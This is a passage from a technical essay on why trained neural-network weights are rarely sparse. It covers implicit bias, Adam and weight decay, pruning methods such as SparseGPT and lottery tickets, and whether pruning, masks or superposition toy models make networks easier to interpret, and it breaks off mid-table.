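It is doubtful how far this carries over to real networks. In problems with many inputs, a two-layer diagonal network may need an exponentially small starting scale to get close to the sparse solution, although deeper ones can start at a much larger scale. Starting with very small weights also slows training, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting scales are right at the edge of the range that leads to the dense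 kind of solution.

Greater width also favors dense solutions. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), making such a network k times wider has the same effect as multiplying its starting scale by √k. The paper has a more encouraging result for classification, in which the network chooses among categories, as a language model does when it predicts the next token. In that setting, training eventually leads to the sparse kind of solution from any starting scale, though this is guaranteed only in the limit of infinitely long training.

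Each hidden unit in a diagonal network is connected to only one input, so the layout singles out the coordinate axes. An ordinary fully connected layer lacks this advantage because every neuron receives every input.

### No preference for the axes

Suppose that two people train the same fully connected network on the same data, but the second person rotates the coordinates of all the inputs. Li, Zhang and Arora showed in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020) that plain gradient descent gives both people the same predictions, apart from differences due to the random starting weights. The first layer's starting weights come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is the same after any rotation, and every later update rotates along with the data. The second person's first layer is therefore a rotated copy of one that the first person could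 have obtained.

So the method can't have a built-in preference for zeros. A vector with many zeros generally has none after a rotation, so a method that favoured zeros would give the two people different kinds of solution. Zeros can still come from the data, for example if an input is useless and there are enough examples to show it, but the method doesn't help to find them.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, showed that for any method with this symmetry, there is a problem in which only one input matters but the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. A penalty on the sum of absolute values breaks the symmetry, and the number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Ng also trained simple classifiers on 100 examples with up to 1,000 inputs, only one of them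 relevant. The error stayed very low with the absolute-value penalty, but with a penalty on the squares it quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Rotationally symmetric methods remain at a disadvantage even when there are more examples than inputs. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no labels drawn at random from probabilities that depend on only s of the d inputs, in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*. With n examples, any rotationally symmetric method has an excess error of at least the order of (d − 1)/n. Gradient descent can reduce this to about s log d / n if each weight is written as a product of two numbers, which is again a diagonal network. If three of 1,000 inputs matter, the two numerators are 999 and about 21, ignoring constant factors.

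*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) describes an experiment that added noisy inputs to an image-classification task. A fully connected network learned weights of almost the same size for the noise as for the image, and classified 71% of test images correctly. A network with product-form weights in its input layer learned much larger weights for the image than for the noise, and reached 85%. Someone reading the first network's weights would have found many sizeable connections to inputs that carried no information.

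A similar argument applies inside a transformer. Every MLP weight has a residual channel at one end, and rotating the residual stream leaves the model's function unchanged. Plain gradient descent therefore has no tendency to set individual MLP weights to zero. This holds even with a ReLU, which distinguishes individual neurons but not the residual channels they connect to.

### What Adam adds

Adam breaks the symmetry because it rescales each weight's updates separately. According to Li and colleagues, Adam preserves only those symmetries that reorder the inputs or flip their signs.

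The effect is visible in trained models. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the channels sometimes had extremely large activations. Kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extreme values are more common, was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The researchers also trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block takes input from the stream or adds to it. The unusual channels disappeared from the stream, but the models learned just as well, so the channels seem to be an unnecessary side effect.

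The researchers suspected Adam but had not trained a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus did so in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a bell curve. With gradient descent plus momentum, which keeps the rotational symmetry, it stayed at the bell curve's level throughout. Adam reached the same loss in about one-sixteenth as many steps, which helps explain why developers accept the side effect.

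The link to sign descent suggests that Adam evens out the weights, although an optimizer that treats the axes as special could in principle favour zeros along them. A few channels with very large activations don't contradict that suggestion, because the weights into all the other channels can still be non-zero. Adam's dependence on the axes isn't reliably useful. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) found classification problems in which Adam learns a better boundary than gradient descent, but a small rotation of the data makes it learn a worse one.

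### How weight decay can switch off neurons

Weight decay, as used in AdamW, shrinks every weight by a small fraction of its size at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A weight of 0.01 is therefore pulled towards zero only a hundredth as hard as a weight of 1. A penalty on absolute values would pull equally hard on both, so it can bring small weights all the way to zero.

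In a ReLU neuron, however, a penalty on squares can act like a penalty on absolute values. Let ‖w‖ be the length of the neuron's vector of input weights (the square root of their sum of squares) and ‖v‖ the length of its vector of output weights. Multiplying the input weights and the bias by a positive number γ and dividing the output weights by γ leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. If the penalty leaves out biases, as is usual in this derivation, it becomes

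γ²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/γ²

The product of the two terms is the same for every γ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Each is then ‖w‖‖v‖, and their sum is 2‖w‖‖v‖. For example, a neuron with input weights of length 4 and output weights of length 1 has a penalty of 16 + 1 = 17. Halving the input weights and doubling the output weights makes both lengths 2 and reduces the penalty to 8. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) concludes from this argument that a neuron's input and output weights have equal lengths wherever the penalised loss is at its minimum.

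The product ‖w‖‖v‖ measures the neuron's overall strength. The penalty is proportional to this strength rather than its square, so each unit of strength adds the same amount to the penalty, even when the neuron is weak. A neuron that reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty should shrink to zero. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) calls this the "secret sparsity of weight decay".

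The penalty favors sparsity of whole neurons because it depends only on the lengths of each neuron's input and output weight vectors. Input weights of (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so they receive the same penalty. With 1,000 residual channels, removing a neuron removes 2,000 weights at once, but the penalty doesn't favor zeros among the 2,000 weights of a neuron that remains. In a diagonal network, each hidden unit has one input and one output, so switching off a unit is the same as removing a connection.

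*PathProx* (2022) notes that gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds these sparse solutions, even though they exist. The rescaling is also only approximate for GELU, and AdamW shrinks the weights in a step separate from the gradient update, so it doesn't necessarily minimise the penalised loss. So although weight decay encourages neuron-level sparsity, any particular model may have little of it.

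### Low rank in attention layers

Attention heads also multiply two matrices together, and a similar calculation applies. A penalty on the squares of the query and key weights becomes a penalty on the singular values of their product, which are the strengths of its input-output directions. Weak directions can vanish, leaving fewer directions and so a lower rank. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) confirmed in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that weight decay significantly reduces the rank of these products, and of the products of value and output matrices. They also found that the lower rank can make language models worse.

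Developers choose the strength of weight decay, usually 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different settings. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, settings between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest error on new text. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. Developers who train for a long time and choose the setting that gives the lowest error on new text would therefore have little reason to use stronger decay. However, Han and colleagues found that models trained with more than 0.1 learned new tasks better afterwards.

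Low rank is also a different kind of simplicity from having many zeros. A matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 2) has rank one, because the second row is twice the first, but all four entries are non-zero. The matrix simply computes the sum 2x₁ + x₂ and sends it to the two outputs in the ratio 1 to 2. A reader has to find the right directions to see this simplicity, because the individual entries don't show it.

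### Why training inside a sparse pattern is hard

If training doesn't produce zeros on its own, engineers can fix some weights at zero in advance and train only the rest. Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, tried this with ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They trained a dense network and gradually removed its smallest weights. They then trained new networks from the start with the removed weights fixed at zero. The new networks ended up clearly worse than the pruned one, although they had the same connections. This happened both with new random starting weights and with the original network's starting weights, the approach behind "lottery tickets".

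The loss fell all the way along a straight line from the sparse starting point to the good solution, the pruned network's weights, but gradient descent took a different route and got stuck. A straight line from where it got stuck to the pruned solution crossed a barrier of high loss. The researchers looked for curved paths around the barrier but found none on which the loss kept falling while the missing connections stayed at zero. When they let all the connections vary, they consistently found paths on which the loss fell almost without interruption. The failed search doesn't prove that no sparse path exists, but it suggests that any such path is much more complicated.

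A dense network's extra connections give it many more directions to move in at every point in training. This can help it avoid getting stuck, even if a good final solution uses only a few of its connections. Similarly, someone who is stuck between two hills when walking only north or south may find a way down by going east or west.

Training can get some of the same benefit without ever using all the connections at once. *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called RigL, which starts from a random sparse pattern. Every 100 steps, it removes some of the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections where the gradients are largest. The table gives the percentage of photographs that versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly. The dense network scored 76.8%.

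| Training method | 80% zeros | 90% zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sparse pattern | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Smaller dense network with a similar number of weights | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| RigL | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| Dense training with gradual pruning | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| RigL, trained five times as long | 76.6 | 75.7 |

With a fixed pattern of connections, the sparse networks did worse than small dense ones. When the connections could change during training, the sparse networks did better, and with long training an 80% sparse network almost matched the full dense network. In a further test, training with a fixed pattern got stuck at a solution. More training with that pattern didn't improve the solution, but switching to RigL, which changes the connections during training, did.

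Sparse networks can outperform dense ones with the same number of non-zero weights. Evci and colleagues trained a version of MobileNet, a compact image network, that was almost twice as wide as the standard one but had 75% of its weights set to zero, so the number of non-zero weights was about the same. It scored 4.3 percentage points higher than the standard dense version, though it also received five times the usual training. On a small model that predicted text one character at a time, however, RigL did not match pruning.

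These experiments suggest that some of a trained network's density is left over from the search for a solution. Gradient descent needs many connections to find a solution, but it does not then remove the ones that are no longer useful. Weight decay can remove whole neurons or directions of an attention head, but neither it nor Adam tends to produce zeros among the weights of the remaining neurons. A network would therefore be dense even if its task needed very few connections, so density alone is poor evidence that the network learned something complicated. To find out how many connections matter, researchers have to remove some and test whether the network still works.

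## How much can be pruned away, and is the rest easier to read?

Engineers have been deleting connections from neural networks since at least the 1980s, mainly to save memory and computing time. In this process, called pruning, they set chosen weights to zero and keep them there. If a network works just as well without most of its weights, perhaps someone trying to understand the network can ignore those weights.

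### Choosing which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning removes the weights that are closest to zero. It takes little compute and often works well, but a small weight can matter a lot. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 100, and a weight of 1 on an input that is usually around 1. Removing the smaller weight changes the neuron's total by about 10, while removing the larger one changes it by about 1. This can happen in practice, because transformers trained with Adam have a few residual channels with extremely large activations. The size of a weight is also partly arbitrary because ReLU neurons allow rescaling.

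A more careful method estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight became zero. After training, the loss is close to a minimum, where its slope is about zero, so the rise depends mostly on how sharply the loss curves. Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced in 1989, gives each weight w a score called its saliency:

½hw²

Here h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w, which measures the curvature of the loss. The method removes the weights with the lowest saliency. In the example, h grows with the square of the input, so the weight of 0.1 has 100 times the saliency of the weight of 1.

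This score assumes that the effects of removing different weights simply add up. Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork introduced in 1992, drops the assumption and lets the other weights adjust to make up for the missing one. The saliency of weight number i becomes

wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

where H is a matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights and [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of its inverse. A companion formula gives the best adjustment to each remaining weight. As Frantar and Alistarh (2023) point out in *SparseGPT*, the method is exact if the loss is the squared error in the output of a single linear layer.

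For example, take a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂, so both weights are 1. Suppose each input has an average square of 1 and their product averages 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Removing the first weight without changing the second causes an average squared error of 1. Raising the second weight to 1.9 reduces that error to 0.19. The first weight can be removed with little error because increasing the second makes up for most of the loss.

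### How much image networks can lose

Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*, trained image classifiers, removed every weight below a threshold, and retrained the remaining weights. AlexNet went from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy, and VGG-16 went from 138 million to about 10 million. Much of the reduction came from a few oversized layers. One fully connected layer held 103 million of VGG-16's weights, and only 4% of them remained after pruning. The convolutional layers kept between 22% and 58% of their weights.

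ResNet-50 is a harder test because it has no layer like that. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) pruned it and a transformer that translates English into German, running more than 4,000 experiments. Simple magnitude pruning did about as well as, or better than, two much more elaborate methods. After some tuning and longer training, a ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights at zero classified 76.52% of photographs correctly, compared with 76.69% for the dense network. A ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights at zero still reached 75.2%, according to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021).

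Gale and colleagues also removed weights at random as a baseline. On the translation task, this did worse than every other method but still gave reasonable results, perhaps because the model could recover as training continued. This suggests that networks survive pruning partly because training adjusts the weights that remain.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Networks that train from the start inside a pruned pattern usually end up worse than the pruned network, as Evci and colleagues found. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, described a way around this for small networks:

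1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the smallest weights, for instance 20%.
4. Set the remaining weights back to their saved starting values.
5. Train again with the removed weights fixed at zero, and repeat from step 3 until few enough weights are left.

The surviving connections, together with their starting values, make up what Frankle and Carbin call a winning ticket. One of their networks, which recognised handwritten digits, had 266,000 weights. A ticket with 21% of those weights reached its lowest error on held-out data in 38% fewer training steps than the full network. Performance fell back to the level of the full network only when 3.6% of the weights remained.

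The starting values were essential. When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random values for them, accuracy fell below the original network's once about 21% of the weights were left. The winning tickets didn't fall below it until 2.9% were left. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that the important part of a starting value is its sign. Giving all the surviving weights in a layer the same size worked just as well, as long as each kept its original sign.

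Gale and colleagues tried the procedure on ResNet-50 and the translation model and could not reproduce the effect. Later work changed step 4 to reset the weights to their values from early in training rather than their initial values. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) used this version on ResNet-50, which kept its full accuracy with 16.8% of its weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability as open problems.

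Frankle and Carbin conjectured that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, one of which may happen to start with weights that train well. Even if they are right, that subnetwork isn't necessarily readable. One that keeps 3.6% of 266,000 weights still has about 9,600, which is 22 times as many as the ARC network that nobody has managed to explain.

### How much language models can lose

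Repeatedly retraining a model with 175 billion weights takes too much computation, so Frantar and Alistarh developed SparseGPT, a pruning method that requires no retraining. They ran 128 passages of web text through the model and recorded the inputs to each layer. They then used the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon to choose which weights to remove from each layer and how to adjust the others, so that the layer's output on those passages changed as little as possible.

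Doing this exactly would require a separate large matrix inversion for every row of weights, because each row loses different weights. SparseGPT instead goes through a layer's inputs in a fixed order and adjusts only the weights that come later in that order. All the rows can then share one sequence of inverses, and a model with 175 billion weights takes about four hours to prune on a single graphics processor.

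The table gives the perplexity of models from Meta's OPT family before and after Frantar and Alistarh removed half of each model's weights. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Weights in the model | Dense | Half removed by magnitude | Half removed by SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 |
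| 1.3 billion | 14.62 | 17,000 | 17.46 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 |

The two largest models did no worse on this test after pruning. SparseGPT could remove 60% of the weights of the 175-billion-weight model, more than 100 billion of them, with little effect on perplexity. Magnitude pruning could remove only about 10% before the model clearly got worse. Small weights therefore matter in these models, at least if nothing compensates for their removal. Larger models were easier to prune, and Frantar and Alistarh speculate that this is because they have more weights than necessary.

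Newer models seem to tolerate less pruning. Researchers often test a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. With SparseGPT, this pattern raised the perplexity of the largest OPT model only from 8.35 to 8.74. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) reports a rise from 5.83 to 21.58 for Llama 3 8B. The comparison is imperfect, because Llama 3 8B is much smaller and was pruned with Wanda, which takes the size of the inputs into account but doesn't adjust the remaining weights. But Meta also trained Llama 3 on far more text per weight, which may have left fewer weights unused.

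Performance falls quickly once more than 60% of the weights are removed. On Llama 2 13B, *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) found that perplexity rose sharply past that point for methods that don't adjust the remaining weights. At 70%, *UniPruning* (2025) found that magnitude pruning and Wanda both raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude. At 80%, SparseGPT left Llama 3 8B with a perplexity of 203, and the improved method in *ROSE* (2026) lowered this only to 172, which still leaves the model too uncertain to be of much use.

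Pruning lowers test scores as well as worsening perplexity. *UniPruning* reports that Llama 2 13B averaged 58.2% on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense before pruning. With two of every four weights set to zero, the model averaged 51.2% under the best pruning method and 46.6% under magnitude pruning. Guessing would score about 31%, so even the best method lost about a quarter of the model's margin over guessing.

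A model can be pruned further if it trains during the pruning. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes a method that removes weights from Llama 2 7B in stages while the rest continue to train. With 90% to 99% of the weights at zero, the model's perplexity was 14% to 25% lower than with ELSA, an earlier method for extreme sparsity. Repairing a model after pruning worked less well, and the outcome depended on which weights had survived. Removing whole structures, such as rows of a matrix, is harder. In the tests in *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), most methods failed at high sparsity, and some produced models with infinite perplexity. Even the paper's own method could not reach 99% sparsity in the smaller Qwen3 models.

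### Does "prunable" mean "really sparse"?

Pruning more than half of a large language model's weights still leaves a network that is dense for someone trying to read it. The largest OPT model has 12,288 residual channels, so with 60% of the weights at zero, each neuron still has about 4,900 input weights and about as many output weights. The 70 billion nonzero weights left in the whole model would take about 2,200 years to read at one per second. Even with 99% of the weights at zero, each neuron would have about 120 input weights.

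The zeros can also be misleading. After Optimal Brain Surgeon prunes the neuron that computed x₁ + x₂, its weights are 0 and 1.9. A reader would conclude that the neuron ignores x₁, although the original depended on both inputs equally. The pruned neuron is a good approximation only while the inputs rise and fall together. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the original neuron outputs 0 and the pruned neuron outputs −1.9.

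The choice of weight to remove was also arbitrary, since removing the second and raising the first to 1.9 would have worked equally well. Each weight is unnecessary only while the other remains. A large network may contain many such pairs and groups, so a pruned network is one of many possible sparse substitutes for the original. Two people who prune the same network by different methods may end up reading different connections.

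Pruning also depends on the basis. In the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), magnitude pruning would delete the two 1s, leaving a matrix that is sparse and easy to read. But the pruned matrix doubles both the sum and the difference of the inputs, whereas the original triples the sum and leaves the difference unchanged. Changing the basis makes the original matrix equally sparse without deleting anything. For the same reason, some researchers prune the virtual weights between features instead of the stored weights.

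### Masks over random weights

A mask specifies, for each weight, whether to keep it or set it to zero. Zhou and colleagues showed that choosing a mask can achieve much of what training does, even when the remaining weights keep their random initial values. They started with an untrained network, which recognised handwritten digits no better than chance (10%). They then trained a copy and used it to choose a mask for the untrained network. Keeping only the weights that were largest after training in the copy raised the untrained network's accuracy to nearly 40%. Keeping only those that were large after training and had not changed sign raised it to about 80%.

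Zhou and colleagues explain this by noting that pruning tends to remove weights that training was already moving towards zero, so setting them to zero completes the move. When they instead froze the removed weights at their random starting values, the networks usually did worse.

They then trained the mask itself and left the weights random. This gave 95.3% accuracy on digits, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best result was 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 version also scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones.

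Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on a much larger scale. They gave every weight a score, trained only the scores, and used the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer. The weights in a layer all had the same size and random signs. A wide version of ResNet-50, using 20.6 million of its 69 million random weights, classified 73.3% of photographs correctly. This matched a trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights. With ordinary training, the wide network reached 78.1%.

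On CIFAR-10, masks worked best when they kept 30% to 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is greatest when half of the weights stay. A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can hold up to about 61 million bits of information, or 7.6 megabytes, which is plenty to store what the network has learned.

The result extends to transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built a translation model by reusing a single layer of random weights with a different mask each time. With word embeddings from a trained model, it scored 98% as high as a small trained transformer on one dataset and 92% as high as a larger one on another.

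These experiments matter to anyone who uses a mask to explain how a model works. Suppose someone trains a mask to find the part of a language model that handles grammar, and the masked model does well on a grammar test. Training the mask may have created that ability, in which case the result shows little about how the original model handles grammar.

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) trained masks and a small output layer for each of three language tasks on BERT, a language model with 110 million weights. As a control, they repeated the search on a copy of BERT with the same word embeddings but random weights everywhere else.

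| Task | Score with trained weights | Score with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 |
| Finding grammatical relations | 86.9 | 54.3 |
| Recognising names | 87.9 | 68.1 |

For parts of speech, most of the score didn't require BERT's trained connections. Those connections made a much larger difference for grammatical relations, which is better evidence that the mask isolated something BERT had learned. In another test, Cao and colleagues limited the mask to 72 bits, each of which kept or dropped one block of weights, and accuracy on the first two tasks was still high. A mask that small can't contain much of the solution, so most of it must come from the trained weights and the output layer.

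### Does pruning make the units clearer?

Frankle and Bau asked whether removing unnecessary weights would make the units of ResNet-50 easier to interpret. Pruning might help by removing clutter, hurt by forcing the network to represent more concepts in each unit, or make no difference.

They counted interpretable units with a method from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which uses images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, textures and objects. For each unit, the method marks the places in the images where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then divides the area where the marked places overlap a concept's label by the total area the two cover. If the result is above 0.05, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. This is a lenient standard. If the marked places and the label "dog" each cover 100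 pixels and share only 10, the result is 10/190, or 0.053, and the unit counts as a dog detector.

Frankle and Bau applied this to 2,048 units in the last group of layers. They removed 20% of the weights at a time, retrained the network after each round, and ran the experiment from three random starts. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until 16.8% of the weights remained, then gradually fell as accuracy began to fall. When 11% of the weights remained, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

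The network needed fewer than a fifth of its connections, but removing the rest made its units neither easier nor harder to interpret. This is evidence against the idea that surplus connections make units hard to interpret.

However, the test only measures what activates a unit, not whether anyone can follow the unit's connections, which might become easier when there are fewer of them. It may also be a poor guide to which units are meaningful. The 2017 paper found that a network's own units are more interpretable than random combinations of them. But *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found that inside ResNet-50's residual blocks, the share of interpretable units tended to rise when the researchers rotated the basis away from the network's own. Comparable tests on pruned language models seem to be rare.

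### A final layer that people can use

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) got a much more encouraging result by making only one layer sparse. The final layer of ResNet-50 combines 2,048 features into a score for each of 1,000 categories. Wong and colleagues kept the features unchanged and fitted a new final layer with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. About 20 features per category were enough for a fairly accurate network. In their main comparison, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

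They then tested whether people could predict what the network would do. In each task, an online worker saw pictures representing five features that the final layer used for some category, along with their weights, but not the category's name. The worker then picked which of three photographs best fitted the features. Workers picked the photograph the network scored highest in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer, but in only 35.6% with the dense layer. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

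One reason is that a few features account for much more of a sparse layer's decision than of a dense layer's. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights for each category, accuracy was 69.8% with the sparse layer and 58.5% with the dense one. The difference was even greater for a version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative. With only the five largest weights, the sparse layer kept its full accuracy of 90.4%, while the dense layer fell from 91.5% to 53.1%, barely better than chance, so a reader would have learned almost nothing about the dense layer's decisions from those five weights.

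The sparse final layer also helped to uncover a flaw in a modified BERT model that detects abusive comments. Engineers had modified the model because it treated words for religions and nationalities as signs of abuse. The sparse layer suggested that the modified model treated them as evidence against abuse. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding the word "christianity" to some abusive comments, and the model stopped classifying them as abusive.

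Wong and colleagues reduced the number of features a reader has to consider but didn't make the features any clearer, which is consistent with what Frankle and Bau found. They worked on the final layer, where every weight leads to a category, whose meaning is already known. A reader still has to interpret the feature at the other end, and the pictures in their main results come from networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, because pictures of ordinary networks' features are often hard to make out. A sparse final layer also leaves the earlier layers unexplained, and most of the weights in a deep network connect two units whose meanings are both unknown.

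### Finding the part that does one task

Researchers can prune a network to keep only the weights it needs for one task, which should leave a much smaller network than preserving all its abilities would. Cao and colleagues did this for BERT and learned mainly where the remaining weights were. The masks for parts of speech kept more weights in the early layers, those for grammatical relations kept more in later layers, and those for names later still. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain how BERT does any of these tasks.

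*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that removes connections between whole components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks, and applies it to models of up to 13 billion weights. The circuits it finds in large models can still have hundreds of connections, and according to the paper, "their full interpretation remains challenging". Each connection also stands for many individual weights. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for circuits in models they had trained to be sparse from the start.

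The paper on edge pruning also warns that a circuit may reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. The neuron with weights 0 and 1.9 has the same flaw on a small scale, and only unusual inputs reveal it.

### When a simplified model misleads

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well simplified models match the originals on unfamiliar data. They simplified attention heads rather than pruning weights, using methods common in interpretability research, such as keeping only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most.

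Friedman and colleagues first studied a two-layer transformer trained on strings of brackets, such as "([]){}", to predict the right closing bracket. There were 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They reduced the queries and keys in the second attention layer from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned.

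A simplified model can also be wrong in the other direction, by following a cleaner version of the algorithm than the network actually uses. In the original model, the second layer gives nearly all its attention to a single earlier bracket, so a natural simplification is to give that bracket all of it. The simplified model matched the original well on new patterns, but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

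Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in a four-layer model trained on Java programs. One attention head appeared to copy words from earlier in the program. After they simplified this head, the model made the same prediction as before for 75% of repeated words in Java, and for as few as 61% in programming languages absent from its training data. The gap was larger for tasks that require a precise rule, such as copying a word or closing a bracket, than for tasks where the answer is clear from nearby text.

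Their explanation is that such methods keep whatever varies most in the sample. In the bracket model, this included whether the nesting depth was odd or even, which is enough for easy cases. Finer distinctions between depths vary less but matter for harder cases.

Pruning methods that use a sample of data to measure how much each weight matters, as SparseGPT does with its 128 passages, can have the same problem. A weight that matters only in rare situations may look useless in such a sample. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers in which pruning hurt performance mainly on a particular subset of images, which people also tended to find harder to classify. A pruned network can therefore have good average accuracy but no longer do what the original did in unusual cases, which are often the ones a reader most wants to know about.

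## Does storing more features than dimensions make weights dense?

Pruning may harm performance mostly in unusual cases because networks spread each rare feature over many weights and use each weight for many features. The superposition hypothesis proposes this kind of arrangement, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes a network that stores more features than it has dimensions as a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser network. In the larger network, each feature has its own neuron and connects to only a few others. The real network packs the same features and connections into fewer neurons. This works only if most features are absent from most inputs, which seems plausible for language. A model may store facts about a person whose name appears less than once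 in a million tokens, and a neuron reserved for that person would almost never be active.

### A toy model of superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. The input x to their toy model is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. The model compresses this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

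h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i in the compressed space. Wᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which sets how much an error on that feature costs.

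In one experiment, the model had five dimensions in which to store 20 features, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the model gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and ignored the other 15. Without the ReLU, it did this however rare the features were, but with the ReLU it began to store extra features in overlapping directions once they were rare enough. The less important features overlapped first, and the most important kept their own dimensions longest.

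The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why rarity matters. The model can drop one feature, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) then recovers x₁ whenever x₂ is absent, and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ whenever x₁ is absent. Errors occur only when both are present. Suppose the features are equally important, and each is present with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 when present. If the model drops one feature, it can do no better than output that feature's mean, which gives a mean squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives a total of p²/3, which is smaller whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, it is about 19 times smaller. If one feature is only a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 0.16, because storing the minor feature brings less benefit but still causes errors on the important one. Elhage and colleagues found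 the same kind of sudden switch between dropping and storing a feature in trained models.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied a much larger version with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow models left out some features completely but still stored more features than they had dimensions. Beyond a certain width, the model stored every feature. That width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, this gives about 265, up to a constant factor, so a few hundred dimensions may be enough to store all 10,000 features.

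### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained the model on five equally important features with two dimensions, each feature being present 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying Wᵀ by W gives the effect of every input feature on every output, before the bias and the ReLU:

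| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
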